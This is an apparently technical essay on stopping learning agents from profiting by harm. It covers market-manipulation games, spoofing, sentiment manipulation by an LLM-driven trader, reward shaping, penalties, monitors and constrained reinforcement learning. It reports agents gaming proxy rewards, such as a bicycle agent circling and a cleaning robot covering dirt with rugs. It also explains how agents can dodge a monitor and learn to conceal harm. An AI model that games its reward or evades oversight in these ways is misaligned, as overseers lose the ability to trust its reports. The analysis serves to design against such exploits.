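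A transaction charge can stop the oscillation. Let the charge on an order of $\xi$ shares be $\theta\xi^2$, and let $G(t)$ be the impact per share that remains after time $t$. Cordoni and Lillo (2020), in *Instabilities in Multi-Asset and Multi-Agent Market Impact Games*, give the threshold for two traders who trade at equal intervals as

$$\theta^* = \frac{G(0)}{4}.$$

The number can be derived from the case of a seller facing a buyer. Define $d = G(0)/2 + 2\theta$. In Schied and Zhang's formula, the seller's last order is proportional to $1/d$ and the one before it to $(1 - G(\tau)/d)/d$, where $\tau$ is the time between orders. The second expression is negative, meaning the seller buys, whenever $G(\tau)$ is larger than $d$. As trading gets faster, less impact fades between orders and $G(\tau)$ approaches $G(0)$. The seller is therefore sure not to buy in the second-to-last order only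 if $d \ge G(0)$, which requires $\theta \ge G(0)/4$. The table's charges are exactly at this threshold, and they add 50% to the cost of an order's own impact.

In Schied and Zhang's simulations, such a charge could even lower both traders' total costs, charge included, if they traded fast enough. *High-frequency limit of Nash equilibria in a market impact game* (2015) likewise found that all participants can be better off on average. But with only three orders, as in the table, the charge raises each seller's expected costs from about 96 to 108 dollars.

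The simple threshold applies to two traders and one asset. *Nash equilibrium for risk-averse investors in a market impact game* (2018) allows any number of risk-averse traders and finds the critical charge numerically. Cordoni and Lillo add assets and find that markets with more traders and more assets are more prone to oscillate if the impact of each trade stays the same. Stability can return if impact per trade shrinks suitably as the market grows, and they cite evidence that real impact depends on the number of traders and the number of assets. Adding agents to a simulator without rescaling the impact formula may therefore create an instability that would not appear in a test with one or two agents.

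### Learning agents that do better than the equilibrium

In these games each trader knows the other's plan, but agents trained by reinforcement learning have to find a plan by trial and error. They may reach an outcome that is better for both than the Nash equilibrium. Economists call this *supra-competitive*, and in retail it usually means that sellers keep prices high without agreeing to.

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, trained pairs of agents that each had to sell 100 shares in ten steps. Impact was linear and permanent, with an extra temporary cost. A lone trader could not have manipulated this market, because orders filled four times as far from the old price as the safety floor requires. In equilibrium, each agent sells quickly at first to get ahead of the other. With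 the paper's settings, this costs each agent about 13.66 on shares worth 1,000, compared with 13.00 if both sold ten shares at every step.

What the agents could observe made the difference:

- Agents that committed to a full schedule in advance settled at the equilibrium.
- Agents that could see the current price, their remaining shares and the time stayed close to it. Redesigning the network to give the price more weight did not change this reliably.
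- Agents that could also see the earlier prices in the episode and their own past orders often both beat the equilibrium, and kept doing so. Their costs settled between the equilibrium and the patient plan, even when training ran to 60,000 episodes instead of 10,000.

Koulouris and Campajola conclude that memory matters because different sequences of orders can lead to the same price, so an agent needs the history to tell how the other has been behaving. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents used this information to punish each other. It also isn't obvious that anyone should object to two sellers who stop racing each other, and at most 66 cents per agent was at stake. The finding matters more where the same ability would let agents keep prices high for customers.

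A second experiment shows how easily a researcher can mistake other behavior for collusion. In a version of the market where each agent paid temporary costs only on its own orders, the agents with fixed schedules also seemed to do better than the equilibrium. But they almost exactly followed the equilibrium path of the original market, and they could not react to each other during an episode.

Withholding the history isn't practical in most markets, since traders can record prices and their own orders. A platform can instead change how much sellers gain by undercutting rivals. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules under which an online marketplace shows customers the sellers that cut their prices. The simplest rule rewards sellers only for their current price. A stronger version also gives a seller that has won the prominent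 position an advantage in later periods if it keeps its price low.

An invented case shows why the later advantage matters. Two sellers have costs of 1 dollar per item and share ten customers a day at a price of 2 dollars, so each earns 5 dollars a day. If the cheaper seller gets all the customers for that day only, cutting the price to 1.90 earns 9 dollars once. The other seller can then cut its price to cost, and neither earns anything afterwards, so patient sellers keep the price at 2 dollars. But if the seller that cuts its price keeps all the customers until the other undercuts it by more than 90 cents, the other would have to sell below cost to win them back. The price cut then earns 9 dollars every day, and the threat of a price war no longer deters it.

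Johnson and colleagues proved that such rules can work even on sellers who are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations with learning algorithms, a platform could need the rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally to get the benefit. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find the platform's rule as well. The learned rules prevented collusion among learning sellers without reducing customers' choice, and they still worked when the sellers' costs differed from those in training. Both papers deal with retail platforms, so they don't establish that an exchange could use the same method on traders.

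### Orders that never trade, and words

An impact model usually starts from completed trades. Real traders also react to orders waiting in the order book, and *spoofing* exploits this. A spoofer displays orders it intends to cancel, to make others believe there is more demand or supply than there is.

If the price in the repaired ten-step market also rises by 20 cents for each unfilled purchase order on display, the agent can profit from orders it later cancels. It buys one share at 101 dollars and displays ten purchase orders at lower prices, which raises the price to 103. It then sells its share at 102 and cancels the orders, and the price returns to 100. The agent has made 1 dollar, whereas the same two trades without the displayed orders would have lost 1 dollar. The market had passed the test, and a record of completed trades would show only the purchase and the sale, not the canceled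 orders.

Spoofing is illegal in the United States, and in 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay about $920 million to settle charges that its traders had spoofed the precious metals and government bond markets. Enforcing the ban requires proving intent, because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. An exchange can remove the opportunity by collecting sealed orders and matching them all at once, so nobody sees an order before it trades. The builder of a simulator can let prices respond only to completed trades, or count displaying and cancelling an order as actions and test every sequence that includes them.

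An agent that can write may also profit by manipulating what other traders read. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement learning agent control of a language model that posted to a social media feed, which the other traders in the simulated market read. The agent learned to raise its profit by choosing the sentiment of its posts. It learned this from the reward alone, without being instructed to mislead anyone.

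Linear impact doesn't prevent manipulation here, because a post can move the price without a trade. An agent that buys, raises the price with a cheerful post, and then sells will profit if the post moves the price by more than the round trip costs. To prevent this, the designer can remove the agent's access to the feed or make the other traders ignore it. Charging for posts would help only if the charge exceeded the largest profit a post could bring, which depends on how many shares the agent can hold.

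### What the model has to contain

A proof that manipulation never pays is meaningful only if the model contains every route by which the agent's actions can affect its wealth. The agent must therefore end a round trip with the same shares, contracts, loans and displayed orders it started with, and its profit must include what it gained on all of them along the way. The test must cover every action that moves the price, including actions other than trades, and the price response must include the orders that other participants' rules will generate.

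The designer can block some ways of profiting from harm instead of modelling them. The model can be much smaller if the agent has no access to derivatives, credit or a public feed. But the restriction must cover everyone who shares the agent's profits. Otherwise, one account can make the losing trades while a second account under the same control profits from the options.

Other learning agents are harder to account for because their behaviour isn't a fixed response that the designer can write into the impact formula. The designer has to test the agents' joint outcome and repeat the test when the number of agents or what they can remember changes.

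Measured impact can hide this dependence. *Transient impact from the Nash equilibrium of a permanent market impact game* (Cordoni and Lillo, 2022) models a seller and an arbitrageur trading in a market where all impact is permanent. An observer who compares only the seller's orders with the price concludes that impact fades, because the estimate includes the effect of the arbitrageur's trades. A simulator built on that estimate would reproduce the fading even after the arbitrageur had left or changed its strategy. A proof of safety that relied on the fading would then no longer apply to the original market.

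## Changing the reward: shaping and penalties

A designer who can't change how an environment responds to the agent may still be able to change the reward. Researchers call this reward shaping, a name that covers two practices. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer adds reward in a restricted form that can speed up learning but leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the looser sense, the designer adds or subtracts whatever reward seems useful, which may change which policy is optimal. To stop an exploit from being optimal, the designer needs a change of the looser kind, which this section calls a *penalty*.

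### A bonus that can't change the goal

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalize it for moving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the reward is 1 for each metre of progress, a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 per lap, because the agent gets 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and is not penalized for moving away on the other.

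Charging the agent for moving away at the same rate removes this incentive. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. For the bicycle this could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

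$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum, with opposite signs, so it cancels. The agent can't control $\Phi(s_0)$, because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the other remaining term goes to zero. Every policy then gains or loses the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same.

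Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't prove a loop earns no extra reward, since single steps can still bring a positive amount. But the total extra reward over the whole task is the same for every policy, so the bicycle agent can't raise it by circling.

In a task that ends, the designer must also set the potential of every final state to zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this condition covers episodes cut off by a time limit as well as those that end naturally. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and the potential is 0 at the start and at the goal but 50 one metre short of the goal. If a time limit ends the episode while the agent is stopped one metre short, and the code leaves the potential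 at 50, the agent keeps 50 in shaping reward, which is more than the 10 it would get for reaching the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other extra reward based on single transitions is safe in every environment, apart from one that rescales the original reward. Bahrpeyma adds that other forms can be safe when the designer knows something about the environment.

### Why shaping leaves an exploit in place

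The same proof shows that if manipulation is the optimal policy in a market, it remains optimal after potential-based shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that the result holds for any transition rule, so it holds for every impact model, including the exploitable ones. The margin between the best harmful policy and the best harmless one also stays the same, because shaping changes both values by the same amount.

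In the 21-step market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the best two-speed plan buys and resells 3.30 shares for an expected profit of about 0.00104. Suppose the designer tries to discourage large holdings by setting the potential to −0.01 per share held. Without discounting, shaping subtracts 0.033 from the agent's reward during the purchases, over thirty times the plan's expected profit, and adds it back during the sales. A round trip starts and ends with no shares, so any potential that depends only on the holding adds $\Phi(0) - \Phi(0) = 0$ to the total reward.

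A potential based on the price doesn't remove the gain under the theorem, even though the price doesn't return to its starting level. In the ten-step square-root market, the nine-share trade leaves the price at 106. If the potential is −2 for every dollar above 100, the price rise subtracts 12 from the agent's reward, which turns the 9-dollar gain into a loss of 3. But the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end, and this final step adds the 12 back. Leaving out that step removes the gain from this trade, but it makes the shaping term a penalty on the closing price, with no guarantee about the optimal policies.

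*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a change to the reward adds the same constant to the return of every trajectory from a given starting state if and only if it is potential-based shaping. Therefore, no choice of potential can make the harmful trajectory worse relative to waiting, and any change that does so must be something other than potential-based shaping.

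Revising the potential during training doesn't help. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showing that the sum still cancels when the potential changes over time, provided each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. If a designer notices the exploit halfway through training and lowers the potential of the states along its path, the exploit remains as rewarding as before.

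Shaping can change how long the agent takes to find an exploit. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for simple learners that keep a table of value estimates, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as using $\Phi(s)$ as the initial estimates. When Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best potential possible, the true value of each square, its learning speed still depended heavily on the initial estimates. With estimates of 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps, while with 0.01 it learned quickly. A potential that makes buying look bad could similarly delay the discovery of the nine-share trade. But more training or wider exploration would remove that protection, because the trade is still the best policy.

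### Advice from language models

Potential-based shaping is more useful when the reward is sound but the source of advice is unreliable. A mistaken potential can slow learning, but it can't make a bad policy optimal, so this kind of shaping is a cautious way to use a language model's judgement.

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's score for progress on a task as the potential. They checked the theorem on a problem with three states and four policies, and one of the potentials they tried was deliberately misleading and 10 to 20 times as large as the main reward. The value of the best policy fell from 0.90 to −5.05, but the same policy remained the best. The example is too small to show whether the language model's scores speed up learning.

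Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this on simulated robot tasks in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They had a vision language model choose which of two images was closer to the goal, then trained a potential on its choices. They capped the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for finishing, so that reaching the goal always brought a positive reward. Because wrong choices could not change the optimal policy, the researchers could use small, cheap models. The potentials still sped up learning, and more accurate choices sped it up more.

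Rewards without the restricted form can help or harm. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds. In a task that required crossing a gap in a field of lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with only the original reward and 38.2% of the time with a reward function that the model wrote in one attempt. Many of the failed functions either let the agent collect bonuses without finishing the task, as the bicycle agent did, or relied on a wrong interpretation of the information that the environment supplied.

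Wang and colleagues then ran short training trials and sent the results back to the model with a diagnosis, so it could revise its code. In a task where the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the success rate rose from 2.3% without extra reward to 97.6%. The revisions may account for less of this gain than it seems, because when the first prompt already contained the same warnings about common failures, revising gave no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three models, after correction for multiple tests.

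In all these studies, the designers wanted the agent to finish the original task. An exploit is a different problem, because the original reward favours it. If the designer used a language model's score as a potential, the nine-share trade would remain optimal even if the model gave it a terrible score. Using the score as a penalty instead could make waiting optimal, but the designer would have to trust the model's judgement.

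### What a penalty changes besides the exploit

A penalty can also change what honest traders do. Suppose an investor in the square-root market wants to buy nine shares and keep them. A single order raises the price to 103 and costs 927 dollars. Nine one-share orders raise the price to 109 and cost 945 dollars in total, so the investor places one order.

Now suppose the designer charges 50 cents times the square of each order's size. The charge on the manipulator's sale of nine shares removes the gain from the nine-share trade. But the investor's single order now costs 967.50 dollars, while the nine small ones cost 949.50. The designer introduced the charge to stop an agent from moving the price, but it gives an honest investor a reason to split the order, which pushes the price up by 9 dollars instead of 3.

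Potential-based shaping could not have had this effect. With a penalty, the designer has to check how it changes the best harmless policy too.

### Which charges can work

The effect of a charge depends on the size of the orders. Suppose the agent in the square-root market may place orders of any size. If it buys $m$ shares at each of nine steps and sells all $9m$ at the tenth, it gains $9m^{1.5}$ dollars before charges. A charge of $a$ dollars per share costs $18am$ dollars, because the agent trades $18m$ shares. A charge of $b$ dollars times the square of each order's size costs $90bm^2$ dollars.

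With only the proportional charge, at 1 dollar a share, the trade loses money in small sizes but makes money once each purchase is larger than four shares. It earns 81 dollars with purchases of nine shares. With only a quadratic charge and $b$ at 1 dollar, large trades lose heavily, but the agent still profits if each purchase is smaller than a hundredth of a share.

Combining the two charges can make the trade unprofitable at both small and large sizes. With a charge of 50 cents a share plus 2.5 cents times the square of the number of shares in each order, the trade breaks even with purchases of four shares and loses money at every other size. Both charges are much smaller than the ones that failed alone.

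Lee proved a general version of this for models that apply the curve to each trade before any fading. Let impact grow as the trading rate to the power $\delta$, and let the charge be

$$\kappa\bigl(a_1|v|^{p_1} + \dots + a_k|v|^{p_k}\bigr),$$

where $v$ is the trading rate, the $a_j$ are positive and the designer can choose $\kappa$. If impact is nonlinear and there is no limit on the trading rate, some finite $\kappa$ removes every profitable round trip exactly when

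$$p_{\min} \le 1+\delta \le p_{\max}.$$

If a trader makes every order in a profitable plan $c$ times as large, the gain grows by a factor of $c^{1+\delta}$, while a charge with exponent $p$ grows by a factor of $c^p$. The term with the smallest exponent is therefore the largest when orders are very small, and the term with the largest exponent is the largest when they are very large. So the charge needs an exponent no larger than $1+\delta$ to stop small manipulations and one no smaller than $1+\delta$ to stop large ones.

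For square-root impact, $1+\delta$ is 1.5. A proportional charge has exponent 1 and a quadratic charge has exponent 2, so neither is enough alone, but the two together are. The same pair works for every concave power law. In real markets, the gap between buying and selling prices already acts like a proportional charge, and temporary impact often acts like a quadratic one.

With a limit on order size, the designer no longer has to worry about very large trades. Only the condition $p_{\min} \le 1+\delta$ remains, so a large enough proportional charge is sufficient by itself. A minimum order size rules out very small trades. If the square-root market accepts only whole shares, a quadratic charge of more than 10 cents times the square of each order stops the nine-purchase plan at every size.

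### Charges in the 21-step market

The market of Tsaknaki and colleagues already has a quadratic charge, because temporary impact costs the trader $0.0003v^2$ on an order of $v$ shares. With $\delta = 0.1$, the exponent to match is 1.1, so increasing this charge can reduce the exploit's profit but never eliminate it. Multiplying the charge by ten makes the orders in the best two-speed plan about thirteen times smaller and cuts the profit from about 0.00104 to about 0.00006.

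Now add a proportional charge of $c$ per share. A plan that makes $n$ purchases of $\alpha$ shares and then sells them all trades $2n\alpha$ shares, so its expected profit is

$$A(n)\,\alpha^{1+\delta} - B(n)\,\alpha^2 - 2nc\,\alpha,$$

where $A(n)$ and $B(n)$ are the same as before. Dividing by $\alpha$ and choosing the most profitable size shows that the plan can't make money at any size if

$$c \ge \frac{(1-\delta)\,A(n)}{2n}\left(\frac{\delta\,A(n)}{B(n)}\right)^{\delta/(1-\delta)} .$$

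The right-hand side is largest, at just under 0.0003, for twenty purchases and one sale, so a charge of 0.0003 per share stops every two-speed plan.

The next table also shows how much an honest buyer of 21 shares, buying one at each step, pays above the starting price under the charges. This amount includes the buyer's own permanent impact.

| Charges | Best two-speed profit | Cost to the honest buyer |
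|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, 0.0003 (original market) | 0.00104 | 0.0273 |
| Quadratic, 0.003 | 0.00006 | 0.0840 |
| Proportional, 0.0003 | 0.0140 | 0.0273 |
| Both, 0.0003 each | none | 0.0336 |

Raising the quadratic charge tenfold triples the honest buyer's cost and still leaves the manipulator a profit. Replacing the quadratic charge with the proportional one makes manipulation over thirteen times as profitable, and only the limit of 15 shares per step stops the profit from growing further. Using both charges raises the honest buyer's cost by 23%.

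However, the combined charge doesn't stop plans with more than two speeds. Suppose the agent buys 0.2 shares at the first step, 0.003 shares at each of the next nineteen, and sells all 0.257 at the last. It still earns about 0.00007 after both charges, because the tiny purchases raise the value of the 0.2 shares it already holds. Each one moves the price more than half as far as buying a whole share would, while the charges on it are negligible.

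A proportional charge of about 0.00045 would stop plans of this shape, but plans of another shape might need a higher one. A charge of just over 0.0013 per share would stop every plan. The largest allowed order, 15 shares, moves the price by about 0.00013, so twenty orders can move it by at most about 0.0026. No share can gain more than that between its purchase and its sale, and the trader pays the charge on both. However, this charge would also double the honest buyer's cost. The smallest charge that stops every plan lies between these two figures, so a designer who wants to spare honest traders has a reason to look for it.

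As in the ten-step market, a longer task needs a larger charge when impact is permanent. With 42 steps, the proportional charge needed to stop two-speed plans rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0006. Lee calculated exactly how the required charge depends on the length of the trading period when permanent impact grows as the square of the trading rate and the charge grows as the cube of that rate. The smallest sufficient charge is about 0.088 times the length of the period. If impact fades quickly enough for its total effect over all time to be finite, as with exponential fading, one charge can be enough for a trading period of any length.

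### Measuring harm and catching it

Trading charges are easy to apply because an exchange records the size of every order. But order size doesn't measure harm, so honest buyers pay too. The designer could target the charge better by applying it only to shares that a trader buys and resells within the same episode. An investor who buys nine shares and keeps them would pay nothing, and a manipulator would pay in full. However, honest firms that buy and sell all day to supply liquidity would then bear most of the cost.

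Outside markets, harm may not be as easy to measure. A designer can't penalize a robot for dirtying a rug unless something in the system detects the dirt. If the measure tracks the harm only loosely, it is a new proxy that the agent can exploit.

Even with a good measure, the designer must decide how heavily to weigh it. One method, which uses Lagrange multipliers, adjusts the weight automatically until the measured harm falls below a chosen limit. If the designer sets a fixed penalty instead, it must take account of how often the harm goes unnoticed. Suppose a harmful policy gains $g$, a monitor detects it with probability $p$, and detection brings a fine of $P$ without taking back the gain. The policy loses money on average only if

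$$P > \frac{g}{p}.$$

If a monitor catches the nine-share trade one time in ten, the fine must be above 90 dollars to outweigh a gain of 9 dollars. A fine of 120 dollars would make the trade lose 3 dollars on average.

Large, rare fines cause other problems. If the monitor wrongly flags one honest order in a hundred, a 90-dollar fine costs honest traders 90 cents an order on average. If detection becomes half as likely, the fine must double, and so does the cost of false alarms. Rare fines are also hard to learn from. An agent that tries the nine-share trade twenty times has a 12% chance of never being fined, in which case it would conclude that the trade is safe. Some training code also clips extreme rewards to keep learning stable, and if it clips the fine to 50 dollars, the trade becomes profitable again.

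The agent can also influence the chance of detection. If the monitor looks only for runs of nine purchases, the agent can buy eight shares, sell them for a gain of 5.37 dollars and never be fined, however large the fine is. The designer would have to compare the gain with the chance of detection for every variant of the trade, because a single profitable variant that the monitor always misses defeats the penalty. When a detector's output is part of the reward, an agent gains as much from escaping detection as from stopping the harm, so training can teach it to conceal what it does.

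## Constraining the agent

When a designer sets a penalty for harm, it can be hard to predict how much harm the agent will still do. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), agents moved around a grid containing lava and received a fixed penalty for entering the lava. In one version of the training, the smallest penalty weight tested, 0.01, cut lava visits to nearly the minimum. With another way of combining the same signals, agents that also faced a second penalty visited the lava more often at weights up to 0.5. A designer who knows how much harm is tolerable can instead set that amount as a limit and let the training adjust the penalty to meet it.

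### The price that enforces a limit

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studies a controller that optimises one quantity while keeping others within limits. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost signal $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary kind. The cost measures whatever the designer wants to restrict, and it is separate from the reward. The agent's problem is

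$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] \le d .$$

The usual way to solve it is to fold the limit into the reward with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$, which gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the multiplier as the price of violating the limit. Training repeats three steps:

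1. Train the agent for a while on the reward $r - \lambda c$.
2. Measure its average cost $J_C$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda + \alpha(J_C - d)$, or with zero if that is negative, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

The multiplier that weights the penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays below it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the policy faster than the multiplier, so the agent has time to adapt to each penalty weight.

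In the ten-step square-root market, the nine-share trade earns 9 dollars. Let the cost be 1 in any episode where the agent buys shares and sells them back, and let the limit be 0.1, so the agent may do this in at most a tenth of its episodes. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the agent always finds its best policy, trading if trading and waiting tie. At a price of zero, it trades in every episode, and the price rises by 0.9 per round. After ten rounds the price is 9, which exactly cancels the gain. Because of the tie, the agent trades for one more round, which raises the price to 9.9, and then it starts waiting. The price falls by 0.1 per round until it is back at 9, and the agent trades again.

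From then on, the agent trades in every episode of one round out of ten and in no episodes of the other rounds. Averaged over training, it meets the limit exactly, but a designer who stops training during one of the trading rounds gets an agent that manipulates the price in every episode.

Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep the agent within the limit throughout training. At each step, it predicts how small changes to the policy would affect reward and the quantity being limited, then makes the change with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the limit. The changes must be small because the predictions are reliable only close to the current policy, and some violations can still occur.

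### Why the best policy may be random

In this example, the best policy within the limit is to trade with a probability of one tenth, which earns an average of 90 cents per episode. Always waiting earns nothing, and always trading breaks the limit. No fixed price makes the agent prefer the random policy. The agent prefers to always trade if the price is below 9 dollars and to never trade if it is above. At exactly 9 dollars, every mixture of trading and waiting is equally good.

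*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who randomly plays each move a third of the time, every strategy does equally well, but only that same random strategy is safe if the opponent can adapt. Likewise, the right multiplier makes the right policy optimal, but also many wrong ones. *ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the expectation that an agent trained on the combined reward with the right multiplier will solve the original problem. The designer faces the problem of ties again, because at a price of 9 dollars the margin between trading and waiting is zero.

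*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by including the multiplier in the state the agent sees and continuing to update it after training. If the price in the example changed after every episode, a deployed agent of this kind would trade in one episode and wait in the next nine.

The randomness can be confined to a few states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with $K$ limits on long-run average costs, an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. Some designers will want no randomness, since it is hard to explain to customers why their treatment was decided at random. But Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

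A limit of zero avoids these difficulties. If costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if harm has no chance of happening. In the example, waiting is then the only policy allowed, and any fixed price above 9 dollars also makes the agent choose it.

### What an average permits

Any limit above zero allows some harm, and a limit on the average doesn't control how that harm is distributed across episodes. An average of $1 of damage per episode could mean $1 in every episode or $1 million in one episode out of a million.

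An agent limited only on average may even prefer a rare disaster. Suppose the square-root market accepts orders of any size, and the designer limits the agent to an average of 18 shares traded per episode. Making the nine-share trade in every episode uses up this allowance and earns 9 dollars per episode. If the agent instead waits in 99 episodes out of 100 and buys 100 shares at each of nine steps in the other, it still trades an average of 18 shares per episode. In that one episode it drives the price from 100 to 190 dollars and gains 9,000 dollars, an average of 90 dollars per episode. The gain from manipulation grows faster than the number of shares traded, so the limit rewards the agent for saving its allowance.

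Kushwaha and colleagues contrast limits on averages with *instantaneous constraints*, which must hold at every step. A robot arm needs this kind of constraint on its torque because exceeding the limit even once can damage the hardware. Instantaneous constraints are harder to learn, so designers often enforce them with an external filter that blocks or alters unsafe actions.

An exchange could refuse any order that would move the price more than 5 dollars from its starting level. This limits the disturbance in every episode, but the agent still has an incentive to cause a smaller one. If it buys 0.3 shares at each of nine steps, the price peaks at 104.93 dollars, and the agent gains 1.48 dollars when it sells.

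### Limiting the means

The price band restricts harm directly. Designers often restrict the means instead, such as the size or speed of orders, hoping to make harm unprofitable. The earlier five-share cap on holdings did make it unprofitable, but only because the agent had to trade whole shares. If fractions are allowed, the agent can buy five ninths of a share nine times, stay within the cap, and gain 3.73 dollars.

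Lee proves that a cap on trading speed fails for a similar reason. The proof covers models that apply a curve to each trade before any fading. It assumes that trading at zero speed has no impact and that the agent may trade at any speed up to $B$. Under these assumptions, every permitted round trip is unprofitable only if impact is linear at all speeds up to $B$. A square-root curve is not linear on any range that starts at zero, so it allows a profitable round trip under any cap above zero.

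Trading more slowly throughout a plan has the same effect as shrinking all its orders, so with square-root impact, a tenfold cut in speed still leaves about 3% of the profit. In Lee's example, impact follows a square root and fades as the inverse square root of time. The trader sells slowly throughout and buys in 64 short bursts towards the end, which earns at least 0.109 with a top speed of about 52. Scaled down to a top speed of 1, the plan still earns about 0.0003. Limits on how sharply the speed may change also fail to eliminate the profit, because scaling the plan down makes those changes gentler too.

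Scaling a plan does not help the agent meet a limit on how often it may change speed, because scaling does not reduce the number of changes. If impact grows as the square of the speed and fades at the same rate as in Lee's example, every round trip with one buying speed and one selling speed loses money. More complicated plans can profit, so testing only two-speed plans would give false reassurance.

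The 21-step market of Tsaknaki and colleagues shows how much profit a tight cap can leave. It normally allows 15 shares per step. If the designer lowers this to 0.06, the agent can still make 18 purchases of 0.01 shares and 3 sales of 0.06, for an expected profit of

$$0.01495 \times 0.01^{1.1} - 0.0378 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.00009 .$$

Without the tighter cap, the best two-speed plan earned 0.00104. The agent can do slightly better under the cap with 15 purchases of 0.024 shares and 6 sales of 0.06, earning about 0.00012. All these orders are small enough to benefit from the market's flawed fill price, but the first plan would still earn about 0.00008 if they were filled at the midpoint.

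An honest investor who wants 21 shares can buy only 1.26 of them in 21 steps and would need 350 steps for the full order.

### The robot that covered the dirt

Constraining harm requires a way to measure it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small environment with such a measure. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which are dirty. It can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot's proxy reward is based on this count. Its true reward is the number of units it delivers to the bin.

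Osei trained one robot on the sensor's reward for 500 episodes. Its final policy covered two units of dirt and delivered none. To correct this, Osei defined a cost of 1 for each unit the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The possible outcomes for a unit of dirt are then:

| Outcome | Proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
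| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the proxy reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so the same holds for the episode's totals:

$$\text{proxy} = \text{true} + \text{cost}.$$

A second robot, trained with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, never covered dirt in its final run and delivered two of the four units, so its true reward was 2, compared with 0 for the first robot. The identity held for both robots, as 2 = 0 + 2 for the first and 3 = 2 + 1 for the second. The second robot's cost of 1 means it ended the run holding a unit of dirt, although Osei describes its policy as free of abandonment.

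The penalty may not be the only reason the second robot did better. The second robot trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first robot never saw. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the second robot's true reward fell back towards the first robot's level. Osei also used a single layout for training and testing.

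Although Osei calls the method constrained reinforcement learning, the multiplier stayed at 2 throughout, so the robot faced an ordinary penalty. Osei derived a stronger guarantee for a hard limit but did not train a robot under one. If something prevents the cost from exceeding $K$ in any episode, then

$$\text{true} \ge \text{proxy} - K$$

in every episode, with no averaging. Blocking the rug action would be easy. Preventing abandonment is harder, because the robot incurs that cost only when time runs out, so the program would have to block any pickup that the robot has no time to deliver.

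The guarantee depends on the cost signal including every exploit. If Osei had listed only covering, the robot could have picked up one unit and held it until the end for a free point. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard where the sensor can't detect it, it would earn a proxy reward of 1 with no true reward and no cost. The identity would then fail, and even under a strict limit, the robot could hide dirt this way without using up its allowance.

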